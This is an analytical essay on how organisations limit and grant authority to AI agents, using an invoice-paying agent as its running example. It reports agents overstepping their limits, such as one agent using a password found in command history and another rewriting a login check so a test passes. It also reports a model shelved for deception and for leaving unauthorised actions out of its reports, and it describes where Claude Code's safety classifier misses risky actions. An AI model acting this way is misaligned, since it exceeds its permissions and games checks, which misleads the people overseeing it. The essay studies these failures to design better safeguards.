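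Relying on an agent to infer limits is risky, and writing them down takes little effort but is not sufficient. In pursuing their stated goals, agents have crossed unstated limits that would seem obvious to most employees. One agent, asked to deploy a service, searched the user's command history for a database password and used it. Another, asked to make a failing test pass, rewrote the login check so that it let everyone in.

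Explaining the purpose might not have prevented either action, since an agent whose only goal is to get the service running has a reason to use the password. As with commander's intent, stating the purpose helps most in situations the principal didn't foresee. If an agent knows that a folder holds records for next month's audit, it has a reason not to overwrite or rename them, even if the only written rule is "don't delete anything".

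Neither benchmark varied whether agents knew the purpose of their task, so there is no direct evidence here on whether purpose or limits work better. The examples suggest using both, as armies do. If there is room for only one, limits are probably the safer choice when a forbidden action would be an efficient way to reach the goal. Emily could have written:

> I want to clear my backlog on Friday. Suggest which messages I could archive or delete. You may read anything in the inbox, but don't archive, delete or send anything yourself. If you think something else is necessary, ask me first.

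The last sentence covers actions she hasn't thought of. Without it, an agent might treat anything missing from her list as allowed.

Software can enforce some limits regardless of what the agent infers, but research on such controls has largely overlooked agents that take actions beyond their instructions when no attacker is involved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed this problem.

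### What the rates mean for ordinary work

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what the user authorised. They started from cases where agents had already overstepped and built every task around a similar situation. If one invoice in 50 presents such a situation, and the agent oversteps on 19.2% of those, it would overstep on about 0.4% of all invoices, or roughly four a month at the imaginary company.

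The company would need invented cases to test for overstepping, as it would for rare kinds of fraud. If the agent oversteps on 0.4% of ordinary invoices, a test on 500 of them would have about a 15% chance of finding no overstepping. A test on a hundred invoices that each contain a temptation would almost certainly find some.

Other features of AuthorizationBench probably make its rate too low. It counts only the unauthorised actions listed in each contract, so an agent that does something else it shouldn't still passes. Runs also stop after five minutes or 35 steps. An agent working overnight has more opportunities to overstep its instructions, and may lose track of one it received hours earlier. *Overeager Coding Agents* also uses short scenarios, with limits of five or ten minutes, and covers only programming work. It tested agents with requests for approval switched off, so its results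 describe agents working unattended.

The two benchmarks also give different results on how much the harness matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which more often stops to ask whether to continue. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so inactivity doesn't explain the low rate. But in AuthorizationBench, the average rates for the three harnesses were between 18.1% and 19.7%, with OpenHands the lowest. The versions, models and tasks all differed, so it's hard to say why the results did. A company can't assume that a harness that did well in one benchmark will restrain its own agent.

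### A model that OpenAI did not release

AI companies now run their own tests for overstepping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 15% of runs, so a model's rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

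A score of zero also calls for caution, since even no failures in 100 tasks would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. OpenAI later added to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, which are closer to ordinary work, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a smaller improvement than the drop from 48% to zero, though the monitors also looked for other kinds of misbehaviour.

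OpenAI planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. People expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Agents are worth delegating to because they can do such tasks. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

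Overstepping instructions is worse when the agent also fails to report it. A principal can correct an agent that discloses what it did, as Emily could have done if her agent had listed the emails it deleted. If the agent leaves the deletions out of its report, she may not find out until she needs one of the messages.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and stood to profit from the release. Its verdict is fairly credible here because it went against the company's commercial interest, but a decision to release a model after equally private tests would deserve less trust.

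In November, OpenAI released a later model, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company that has tested whether its agent stays within its limits with GPT-6 Astra would have to repeat those tests before switching, even if the new model pays invoices more accurately.

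## How permissions are scoped

Clear instructions make an agent less likely to overstep, but some agents overstep anyway, so a principal also needs software that blocks certain actions regardless of what the agent has inferred. To build it, the principal has to turn a loose grant of authority into conditions a computer can check.

### From a sentence to an enforced limit

Suppose the invoice agent has passed its test for $5,000 payments, and the finance manager decides that it may "pay routine invoices". Software can't enforce that sentence until somebody has answered six questions:

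- Which resources may the agent use? It needs one payment account, but not the payroll account at the same bank.
- Which operations may it carry out? Reading, drafting, paying and deleting are separate operations.
- How much may it spend, in one payment and in total?
- How long does the permission last?
- May the agent pass it on to another agent?
- Which actions need a person's approval first?

Permissions should follow the rule of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s and says that a program or person should get only the access needed for the current task. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives the example of an agent that checks a bank balance and so should have no permission to spend the money.

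Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary software, because an agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can list beforehand exactly what access it will need. Users who have to approve each new permission may eventually grant broad access just to stop the interruptions. Bucci and colleagues call this authority creep.

Expiring credentials let a company grant access for a task without leaving it open afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but grant access to sensitive systems only for the duration of the task. A leaked or forgotten credential then stops working on its own, although one that expires too soon interrupts legitimate work. Zhu and Cai point out that even standing permissions need a renewal date and a budget, because an agent that acts every week may continue after the company's policy has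 changed.

The agent shouldn't be the one to check its own limits. Bucci and colleagues describe a proposal by Alan Karp, the draft's editor, for a separate program, containing no AI, that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. For invoices, such a payment service could work like this:

1. The agent asks to pay a particular invoice and states the supplier and the amount.
2. The service takes the supplier's bank details from the company's own register, not from the agent's request.
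3. It compares the amount with the cap and adds it to the running totals for that supplier and that day.
4. If every check passes, it creates a credential that works for this one payment and expires after ten minutes.
5. It makes the payment and records which agent asked and under which permission.

If a check fails, the service refuses the request or sends it to the clerk. It also refuses anything the company hasn't listed. The agent can still be wrong about whether the goods arrived, but it can't send money to an account outside the register, however confident it is.

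This design also reduces the risk of an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with valid access uses it for someone who has none. An agent with a general bank login faces this risk whenever it reads a message from outside. If its credential covers only one payee and one amount, there is much less to misuse.

### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

Whether an action needs approval depends mainly on whether it can be undone and on its blast radius, meaning how much damage it could do if it is wrong. Anthropic combined the two in a 0-to-10 scale for grading harm in programming sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

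Drafting a payment is reversible and affects one invoice, so approval would add nothing. Changing a supplier's bank details is also reversible in principle, but every later payment to that supplier uses them, and the company may not notice a mistake until the money has gone. The change should therefore require approval even though no money moves at the time.

The company can make an action easier to reverse. If the payment service holds each payment overnight, anyone who spots a mistake that day can cancel the payment. The company can also split an action into a safe part and a dangerous part. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the examples of an agent that may put a hold on an air fare but not buy the ticket, and one that may disconnect an infected computer from the network but not delete its data.

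In the invoice agent's permissions below, a "routine" invoice is an electronic one from an existing supplier whose bank details haven't changed. The $5,000 cap comes from the test, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Action | Resource | Limit | Duration | May the agent pass it on? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Invoices, orders and delivery records | No changes | 90 days, then renewal | Yes, for one invoice at a time | None |
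| Prepare a payment | Draft queue | Any amount | 90 days, then renewal | Yes, for one invoice at a time | None |
| Pay a routine invoice | Payment account | $5,000 per payment, $10,000 per supplier per week, $40,000 per day | One payment, ten minutes | No | None |
| Pay any other invoice | Payment account | The exact payee and amount approved | One payment, same day | No | Clerk, plus the finance manager above $50,000 |
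| Cancel a payment | Payments the agent has scheduled | Only before the bank sends the money | 90 days, then renewal | No | None |
| Write to a supplier | Address in the supplier register | Three standard messages about an open invoice | 90 days, then renewal | No | None for these, clerk for anything else |
| Change bank details | Supplier register | Propose a change only | Until the clerk decides | No | Clerk, after phoning a number already on file |
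| Delete records, cancel contracts or change permissions | None | No access | Never | No | Staff do these themselves |

The daily limit protects against faults that affect many payments at once. If the clerk reviews the payments every evening, the agent can lose at most $40,000 before somebody can notice. If the clerk reviews them only on Fridays, it can lose up to $200,000.

The rule about messages is the crudest in the table because software can't reliably tell whether an email commits the company to something, though it can easily compare an amount with $5,000. An agent with free use of the mail account could cancel a supplier's contract with a single email. Limiting the agent to three standard messages prevents this, but also stops it from sending useful messages that nobody anticipated.

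### The delegation envelope

Fixed limits work when the conditions are easy to check. Many aren't, such as whether a bill is a duplicate or whether an order really covers the goods. Armesto and Kolb propose a way to include uncertain conditions. An action is inside the agent's "delegation envelope" if it meets four of them:

- meaning: the action is what the principal asked for
- evidence: it relies on current and permitted sources
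- method: the agent has followed the required procedure
- authority: the agent's role allows the action

In one example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. It must use flight data less than 15 minutes old and the current version of the travel policy. It may act alone only if the new flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive. It must ask before rebooking an international trip.

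When some conditions are uncertain, the agent may act only if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb don't say how high the threshold should be, but the rule for deciding how much to delegate can supply a value. With a gain of $40 from a correct payment and $10 from the clerk's alternative, the agent may act alone if its chance of error is below 30/(40 + L), where L is the possible loss. The threshold is therefore 1 − 30/(40 + L).

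Paying a $200 invoice for printer paper is a low-risk action, with a threshold of 1 − 30/240, or 87.5%. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the bill is genuine and unpaid, and a 98% chance that the order and delivery records are right. The payment service has checked the method and the authority, so those two conditions are practically certain. If the two uncertain conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, so the agent may pay.

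Paying a $60,000 invoice for a machine is a high-risk action. The probabilities are the same, but the threshold is now 1 − 30/60,040, or 99.95%, so 97% is far too low. The payment also exceeds the agent's cap, so it fails the authority condition. The agent should prepare the payment and send it to the clerk, who can phone the supplier for stronger evidence. Because the amount is above $50,000, the clerk and the finance manager must both approve it to supply the missing authority.

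The two uncertain conditions may well be related, since a forged invoice could come with a forged delivery note. That hardly matters in this example, because the combined probability must lie between 97% and 98% however they are related. Bad estimates matter much more. To show that an agent is right 99.95% of the time, the company would need about 6,000 payments without a mistake, but it receives only a few invoices this large each month. A probability threshold is therefore most useful for small actions, where the company can check the estimates against results, while fixed rules are safer for large ones.

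People also disagree about what an instruction authorises. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an agent would be authorised to make each of 106 possible changes in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority either way. An agent can't be 99.95% sure that an instruction authorises a change when careful readers disagree about whether it does.

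A series of actions can be forbidden even if each one is allowed. Many companies let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add conditions on the whole sequence, including its order and total risk. For example, the invoice agent may not confirm a change of bank details that it proposed itself.

Their paper is conceptual and reports no tests. Both work for a company that develops systems of this kind, which gives them a reason to favour the approach. The list of conditions is probably the most useful part, because the agent can use it to identify what is missing. More reasoning won't update an old travel policy or supply missing authority, so the agent should fetch the current policy in the first case and ask a person in the second.

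### When an agent delegates to another agent

The invoice agent might hand part of its work, such as reading a long delivery note, to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to narrow with each handoff. An agent that delegates should pass on only the access the smaller task requires, and never more than it holds itself. The agent reading the delivery note could then open only that note, for a few minutes, and a fault in that agent couldn't affect the payment account.

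Tomašev and colleagues also propose "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. An agent can be good at a job but bad at judging who else can do it. The invoice agent may have paid thousands of bills correctly without showing that it can pick a reliable assistant. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it passes on access. The Army's commanders face the same problem, but they usually have more information about their subordinates' training than one agent has about another's.

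Narrowing each permission isn't enough to limit the total authority delegated. Suppose the company let the invoice agent pass on its authority to pay, and that agent gave ten others a daily budget of $40,000 each. None would have more authority than the invoice agent, but together they could spend $400,000 a day. The payment service has to count all their payments against one shared budget.

Each agent in the chain also needs its own credential. If the invoice agent shares its login with an assistant, the company can't tell which of them acted, or revoke the assistant's access without revoking the invoice agent's too. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, and reserve the word "delegation" for grants that the company can trace and revoke separately. Such grants let the company trace a bad payback through the chain to the person who started it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that this tracing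 is much of a deterrent, because nobody can punish a program that existed for a few seconds.

Bucci and colleagues also oppose banning agents from passing permissions on. People who face such bans tend to share passwords, which exposes more than the one permission needed and hides who used it. This argument is good for harmless permissions, such as reading one invoice, but weaker for payments if the agent never holds the bank login and the service applies the same limits to every request. In the table above, the agent can therefore pass on permission to read and draft, but not to pay.

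Two standard protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. Zhu and Cai note that neither establishes that a tool is safe, that access is as narrow as it should be, or that another agent can do what it advertises.

### Scales of autonomy

Many organisations summarise an agent's permissions as an autonomy level, which indicates how much the agent may do before a person must be involved. Zheng and colleagues describe ExxonMobil's scale, which has five Allowed Autonomy Levels, and compare it with a 2025 scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang that is based on the user's role.

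| Level | Allowed Autonomy Levels | Feng, McDonald and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": a person does the work and calls the agent for single tasks | Operator: the user plans the work or approves actions |
| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act | Collaborator: control passes back and forth |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision | Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work |
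| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve each action | Approver: the user steps in when the consequences are high |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent runs the operation | Observer: the user watches and can shut the agent down |

Level numbers aren't interchangeable between autonomy scales. An agent that must wait for approval before each action is at level 1 on the user-role scale but could be at level 3 on ExxonMobil's. A contract that permits "level 3 autonomy" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

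ExxonMobil has used its levels to restrict two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Reviewers judged it technically capable of level 4 but allowed it only level 3, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could have operated at level 3, but the company limited it to giving advice because its conclusions are hard to verify and the wrong equipment is hard to remove from a well. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at levels 1 to 3. The two cases show how reviewers can apply the scale, but they don't include a comparison with what would have happened at a higher level.

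A single autonomy level doesn't describe a whole agent well. On ExxonMobil's scale, the invoice agent is at about level 4 when it pays routine invoices, level 3 when it pays larger ones after approval, and level 2 when it proposes new bank details. Averaging these levels would be useless, and reporting only the highest would overstate the agent's independence.

Zhu and Cai would replace the single scale with three dimensions: what an agent may change, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the real world. These dimensions distinguish an agent that pays one bill today from one that is allowed to pay bills every week for a year. A single number could easily put both on the same level. A scale is still useful for a first conversation with managers or lawyers, but the company needs the permission table to configure the software.

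### Claude Code's auto mode

Programming agents run so many different commands that nobody could list them all in a table. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for this situation, introduced in March 2026, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions always go ahead, as do those that match narrow rules the user has set.
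2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review, because version control keeps the old copies.
3. Everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier. This includes system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step over the same information and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which is slower and uses more compute, is rarely needed.

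The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown outside sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. By default it trusts only the project the user is working in. It counts an action as authorised only if the user asked for it, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a whole batch of them.

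Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results of its tools from the record before the classifier processes it, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't identify where a detail came from, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

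When the agent delegates a task, the classifier checks it before a second agent receives it, because the second agent could otherwise mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions before the results return to the first, but at that point it only adds a warning. After a blocked action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user.

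Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions, but it lets through more dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request didn't cover overwriting the project's history.

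Anthropic's sample may also make the classifier look better than it is. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

### Why an independent test found far more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for administrative work on software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent should act on, how widely, or how risky the action was. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto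 mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

The classifier never examined 36.8% of the actions, because they were edits to project files, but this explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Machine Heart's counts imply that 64 of the 115 misses were actions the classifier had examined and allowed.

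The larger reason is that Ji and colleagues chose requests for which authorisation was hard to judge. Most of the misses in Anthropic's own data also involved that judgement. Ji and colleagues regard the two results as compatible because the workloads were so different. Neither figure is auto mode's general miss rate. A team that gives its agents precise instructions probably has a miss rate closer to Anthropic's figure, while one that gives vague instructions such as "tidy up the old jobs" may be closer to Ji and colleagues' figure.

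Since that test, Anthropic has changed auto mode so that its classifier receives more information about the project, including whether a destination is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, which tests AI safety, attacked the classifier with invented dangerous actions before and after some of these changes, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than ordinary overstepping, so the improvement may not extend to ambiguous requests. In August Anthropic began making auto mode the default, after finding that it caught more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

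Users can also set fixed rules that forbid an action or require their approval for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply before the classifier makes any decision. Rules that forbid an action hold in every mode, even the one that skips approval requests. Anthropic has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

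The invoice company could combine the two methods in the same way, with fixed limits on payments and a classifier for messages to suppliers. Suppose its agent attempts four unauthorised messages a month. A classifier that misses 17% would let through about two every three months, while one that misses 81% would let through more than three a month. The company can bring the miss rate closer to 17% by naming the supplier and invoice number in each instruction. The agent can't pay more than $5,000 without the clerk, whatever the classifier's miss rate.

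## How authority is raised and withdrawn over time

The invoice agent's standing permissions expire after 90 days. The finance manager can then renew them, widen them or take some away. By then the agent will have a longer record, and it may be running on a different model. Medicine and aviation have made similar decisions about people for decades.

### How doctors earn less supervision

Medical schools and hospitals long treated time spent in training as a sign of competence. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviews 478 studies of a newer approach, which dates from 2005. An entrustable professional activity is a piece of a doctor's work, such as managing a patient with a blocked airway, that supervisors can hand over in stages. Trainees earn independence separately for each activity.

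Each activity has a written description. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* gives an example from occupational therapy, which covers the activity's limits, the risks if it goes wrong, the evidence supervisors should use, the level of supervision expected at each stage of training, and an expiration date. The description resembles the invoice agent's permission table but also specifies what evidence would change the permission.

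Taiwan uses a five-level scale for ear, nose and throat specialists. At level 1 the trainee only watches. At level 2 a supervisor is directly involved, and at level 3 the supervisor is further away and steps in when needed. At level 4 the doctor works independently, and at level 5 the doctor supervises juniors. For airway cases, trainees should reach level 2 in the first year of specialist training and level 5 in the last. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a similar scale for radiation technologists that splits level 3 into three steps: the supervisor checks every item, then only the key items, then items only if needed. The invoice company could reduce its clerk's checking in the same way.

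A doctor can be ready for one activity but not another. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, 98% of graduating residents were ready to care for newborns unsupervised, but only 53% were ready to handle behavioural and mental health problems.

### How well supervisors judge

A single supervisor's rating is weak evidence of competence. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 Taiwanese residents. Differences between residents explained only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. About 21% came from differences between supervisors, including how particular supervisors rated particular residents, and 40% came from the individual encounter or from error.

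Averaging more ratings gives a more dependable result. Chen and colleagues scored dependability from 0 to 1. An average of ten ratings scored 0.65, and an average of 30 scored 0.80 if the ratings came from six supervisors and covered six activities in four settings. With ten ratings, a resident who averages level 4.0 could plausibly belong anywhere between 3.2 and 4.8. These figures describe a resident's overall readiness. There is much less evidence about any one activity, because the typical resident's 87 ratings were spread over 11 activities, or about eight for each.

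The number of assessors matters as much as the number of observations. According to *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy*, nine observations from three assessors were reliable enough to use, but 40 observations from two assessors were not. Estimates of the number needed vary widely. *There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment* found that 12 assessments by four supervisors could be enough in anaesthesia, though its analysis covered only 20 trainees. *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?* examined 53,565 assessments of medical students, found that a median of 60 observations was needed, and concluded that such ratings were not consistently reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

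There is some evidence that supervisors' ratings predict how doctors perform later, though it comes from Milestones, a related American rating scheme. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) found that surgeons' ratings near the end of training were associated with their patients' complication rates early in practice. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors with higher ratings got slightly better reviews from patients. The same paper also cites a study of surgeons that found no association with complications or deaths. Only 10 of the 478 studies that Fernandes and colleagues reviewed were randomised trials, so it is hard to say how much patients benefit from granting independence this way.

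A company can test an AI agent far more often than a hospital can test a doctor. But if one clerk judges all of the agent's live work, the evaluation depends on one person's judgment, as it does for a trainee doctor with a single assessor. The company would do better to share the checking among three or four people.

### Ratings for aircraft and weather

American aviation rules divide a pilot's authority by aircraft and by conditions. A pilot needs a separate type rating to command each type of jet or large aircraft, so a captain with 10,000 hours in a Boeing 737 must still qualify on the Airbus A320 before commanding one. Flying in cloud requires an instrument rating. An airline captain with fewer than 100 hours in command of a type normally needs half a mile more visibility to land than a more experienced captain, and must see the runway from 100 feet higher.

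A pilot can also lose authority without making a mistake. Pilots who haven't made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days may not carry passengers. To fly on instruments, pilots must have practised six approaches in the past six months, and if they go another six months without enough practice, they have to pass a check.

These rules depend on someone deciding correctly when an aircraft has changed enough to require new training. When Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, the American regulator let pilots of older 737s fly it after a short computer course. The MAX had new software that could push its nose down, and most pilots did not know about it. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the regulator required simulator training. A company faces a similar decision when a vendor updates the model behind an agent without changing the model's name.

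An unchanged model's permissions should still expire because its work changes, as when suppliers adopt new invoice formats or fraudsters try new tricks. Unlike a pilot, the model doesn't get out of practice.

### When good evidence stops applying

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026), the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari proposes ACCA, a way to adjust an agent's authority as conditions change. It distinguishes valid evidence, which is genuine and up to date, from applicable evidence, which fits present conditions. A test of a trading agent in a calm market is still valid after the market crashes, but it no longer shows that the agent can trade safely.

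Evidence that is valid and applicable supports a claim, such as "this agent can trade safely on its own". The owner's policy specifies how much authority each supported claim justifies. The owner also sets an upper limit on authority, which no evidence can raise.

Shajari tested this with trading software connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence justified $10,000. When the market moved outside the tested conditions, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent got its earlier authority back, although the agent hadn't changed.

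An approval can become outdated while an order is waiting. ACCA therefore gives each state of the agent's authority a version number and attaches that number to every approval. Suppose the agent gets approval for an $8,000 order under version 41, when its limit is $10,000, and the order joins a queue. Market conditions then worsen, the limit falls to $1,000, and version 42 begins. Before sending the order, the software compares the approval's version number with the current one and blocks the order because they differ. The agent can apply again, but the order exceeds the new limit.

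Nobody edited the policy in this example, so a system that rechecked approvals only after a policy change would have sent the order. ACCA would also refuse a $500 order approved under version 41 until the agent obtained a new approval, even though the order is within the new limit. The extra approval is a minor inconvenience that keeps the rule simple.

In the test, the software rejected an order approved under version 1 because version 2 had already begun, and nothing reached the simulated broker. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority or version number. Two owners had identical evidence but different policies, so after the same market change one had a $1,000 limit with no live trading and the other had a $5,000 limit with live trading. Evidence therefore determines authority only after someone has decided how much risk to accept.

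The tests show that the software follows its own rules in one domain, in scenarios its designer chose. They gave the software the change in the market directly, but noticing that conditions have changed may be the hardest part of real trading. They covered lowering and restoring authority, but not raising it to a new level, and they didn't compare ACCA with a simpler system. If a real broker had already accepted the order, a new version number would come too late to stop it.

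Version numbers would suit the invoice company because its payment service holds payments overnight. If the company cuts the agent's authority at 6 p.m., the payments approved earlier that day carry the old version number, so the service can send them to the clerk.

### Four hundred hours with a robot

*ARC*, the framework for robots from the company Wybe Labs, proposes explicit numbers for promotion. Each grant of authority covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. In its example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts under supervision and can earn more independence if it meets four conditions:

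- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of something the robot did
- a fixed fallback routine, which ends with calling a person and waiting, followed correctly at least 98% of the time
- no unresolved incident involving an injury or a near miss

Over 400 hours, the second condition allows one intervention. Meeting it is weak evidence that the true rate is as low as 0.25 per 100 hours. One intervention in 400 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2 per 100 hours, by the arithmetic used for invoices, which is almost five times the limit. A robot that needs help once every 100 hours on average would have a 9% chance of passing. To show a rate below 0.25, the care home would need about 1,200 hours with no interventions, or 1,900 with one.

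As with the clerk's checks, the count depends on how attentive the supervisor is. ARC's conditions don't set a minimum number of supervisors or test whether supervisors notice mistakes, and the medical evidence suggests they should do both. Wybe Labs describes its thresholds as informed proposals rather than validated values.

ARC's rules for withdrawing authority are stronger. If the robot stops meeting the conditions, it automatically drops one level. A minor injury or near miss suspends the grant, while an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. A good record in a care home doesn't count towards working in private homes. A robot that keeps learning at its site can't reach the highest level of independence open to one whose software is frozen, because it has changed since it earned its record.

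### A promotion and demotion rule for the invoice agent

The invoice company could combine these ideas in a series of increasing payment limits. The acceptable error rate at each limit determines the number of test invoices, and each test allows up to two mistakes.

| The agent may pay alone | Evidence that opens this step |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it drafts payments for the clerk | A trial on past invoices, with no access to money |
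| Routine invoices up to $500 | At most 2 mistakes in 115 payments, and no overstepping on 100 invoices that each contain a temptation |
| Routine invoices up to $5,000 | At most 2 mistakes in 1,050 payments, the overstepping test again on new cases, and a test with invented frauds |
| Routine invoices up to $10,000 | At most 2 mistakes in 2,110 invoices of $5,000 to $10,000, and the same two further tests |

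The agent may request a higher limit, but someone else has to select the test invoices and count the mistakes. Each test should reflect the work that the next increase would add. If the company receives 50 invoices a month between $5,000 and $10,000, it will need three and a half years to collect 2,110 of them. It could use old invoices instead, although its archive records only mistakes that somebody noticed. Raising the limit would save the clerk only about two and a half hours a month, so the company might sensibly leave it at $5,000.

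Some events should return the agent to drafting at once:

- The agent works around a limit, or leaves an unauthorised action out of its report.
- The payment service's log or the clerk's regular checks stop working.
- The vendor changes the model.

Splitting a $9,000 invoice into two payments to stay under the cap is a reason to demote an agent, but submitting a payment request that the service refuses is not, because the agent should ask when it is unsure.

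Ordinary mistakes call for a slower response. Suppose staff check 100 randomly chosen payments a month, and the agent drops one step if they find three mistakes among the latest 300. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 0.4% chance of making that many, while one with a rate of 2% has a 94% chance. Demotion needs less evidence than promotion because a needless demotion wastes staff time, while leaving a faulty agent in place could cost up to $40,000 a day.

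This check is still slow. If the agent's error rate rises to 2%, staff will take about six weeks on average to find three mistakes, and the agent will have made about 30 by then. So the company shouldn't wait for mistakes to accumulate when it already knows something important has changed.

| What changed | Authority until the tests are done | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model, even if its name is the same | Drafting only | Everything |
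| The agent's instructions | Payments up to $500 | Accuracy, and whether it stays within its limits |
| A new tool | Unchanged, with the new tool switched off | Whether the agent oversteps when it has the tool |
| Notes the agent saves for itself | Unchanged, with new notes switched off | Accuracy on invoices the notes might affect |
| A new currency or invoice format | Unchanged for other invoices; the clerk handles the new kind | Accuracy on the new kind |

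ACCA supports a selective approach, in which an owner keeps the parts of an agent's authority for which the old evidence still applies and suspends the rest. Deciding which evidence still applies takes judgment, as the 737 MAX showed. A changed instruction about date formats might also affect how the agent reads amounts, so the company should retest more than the feature it meant to change.

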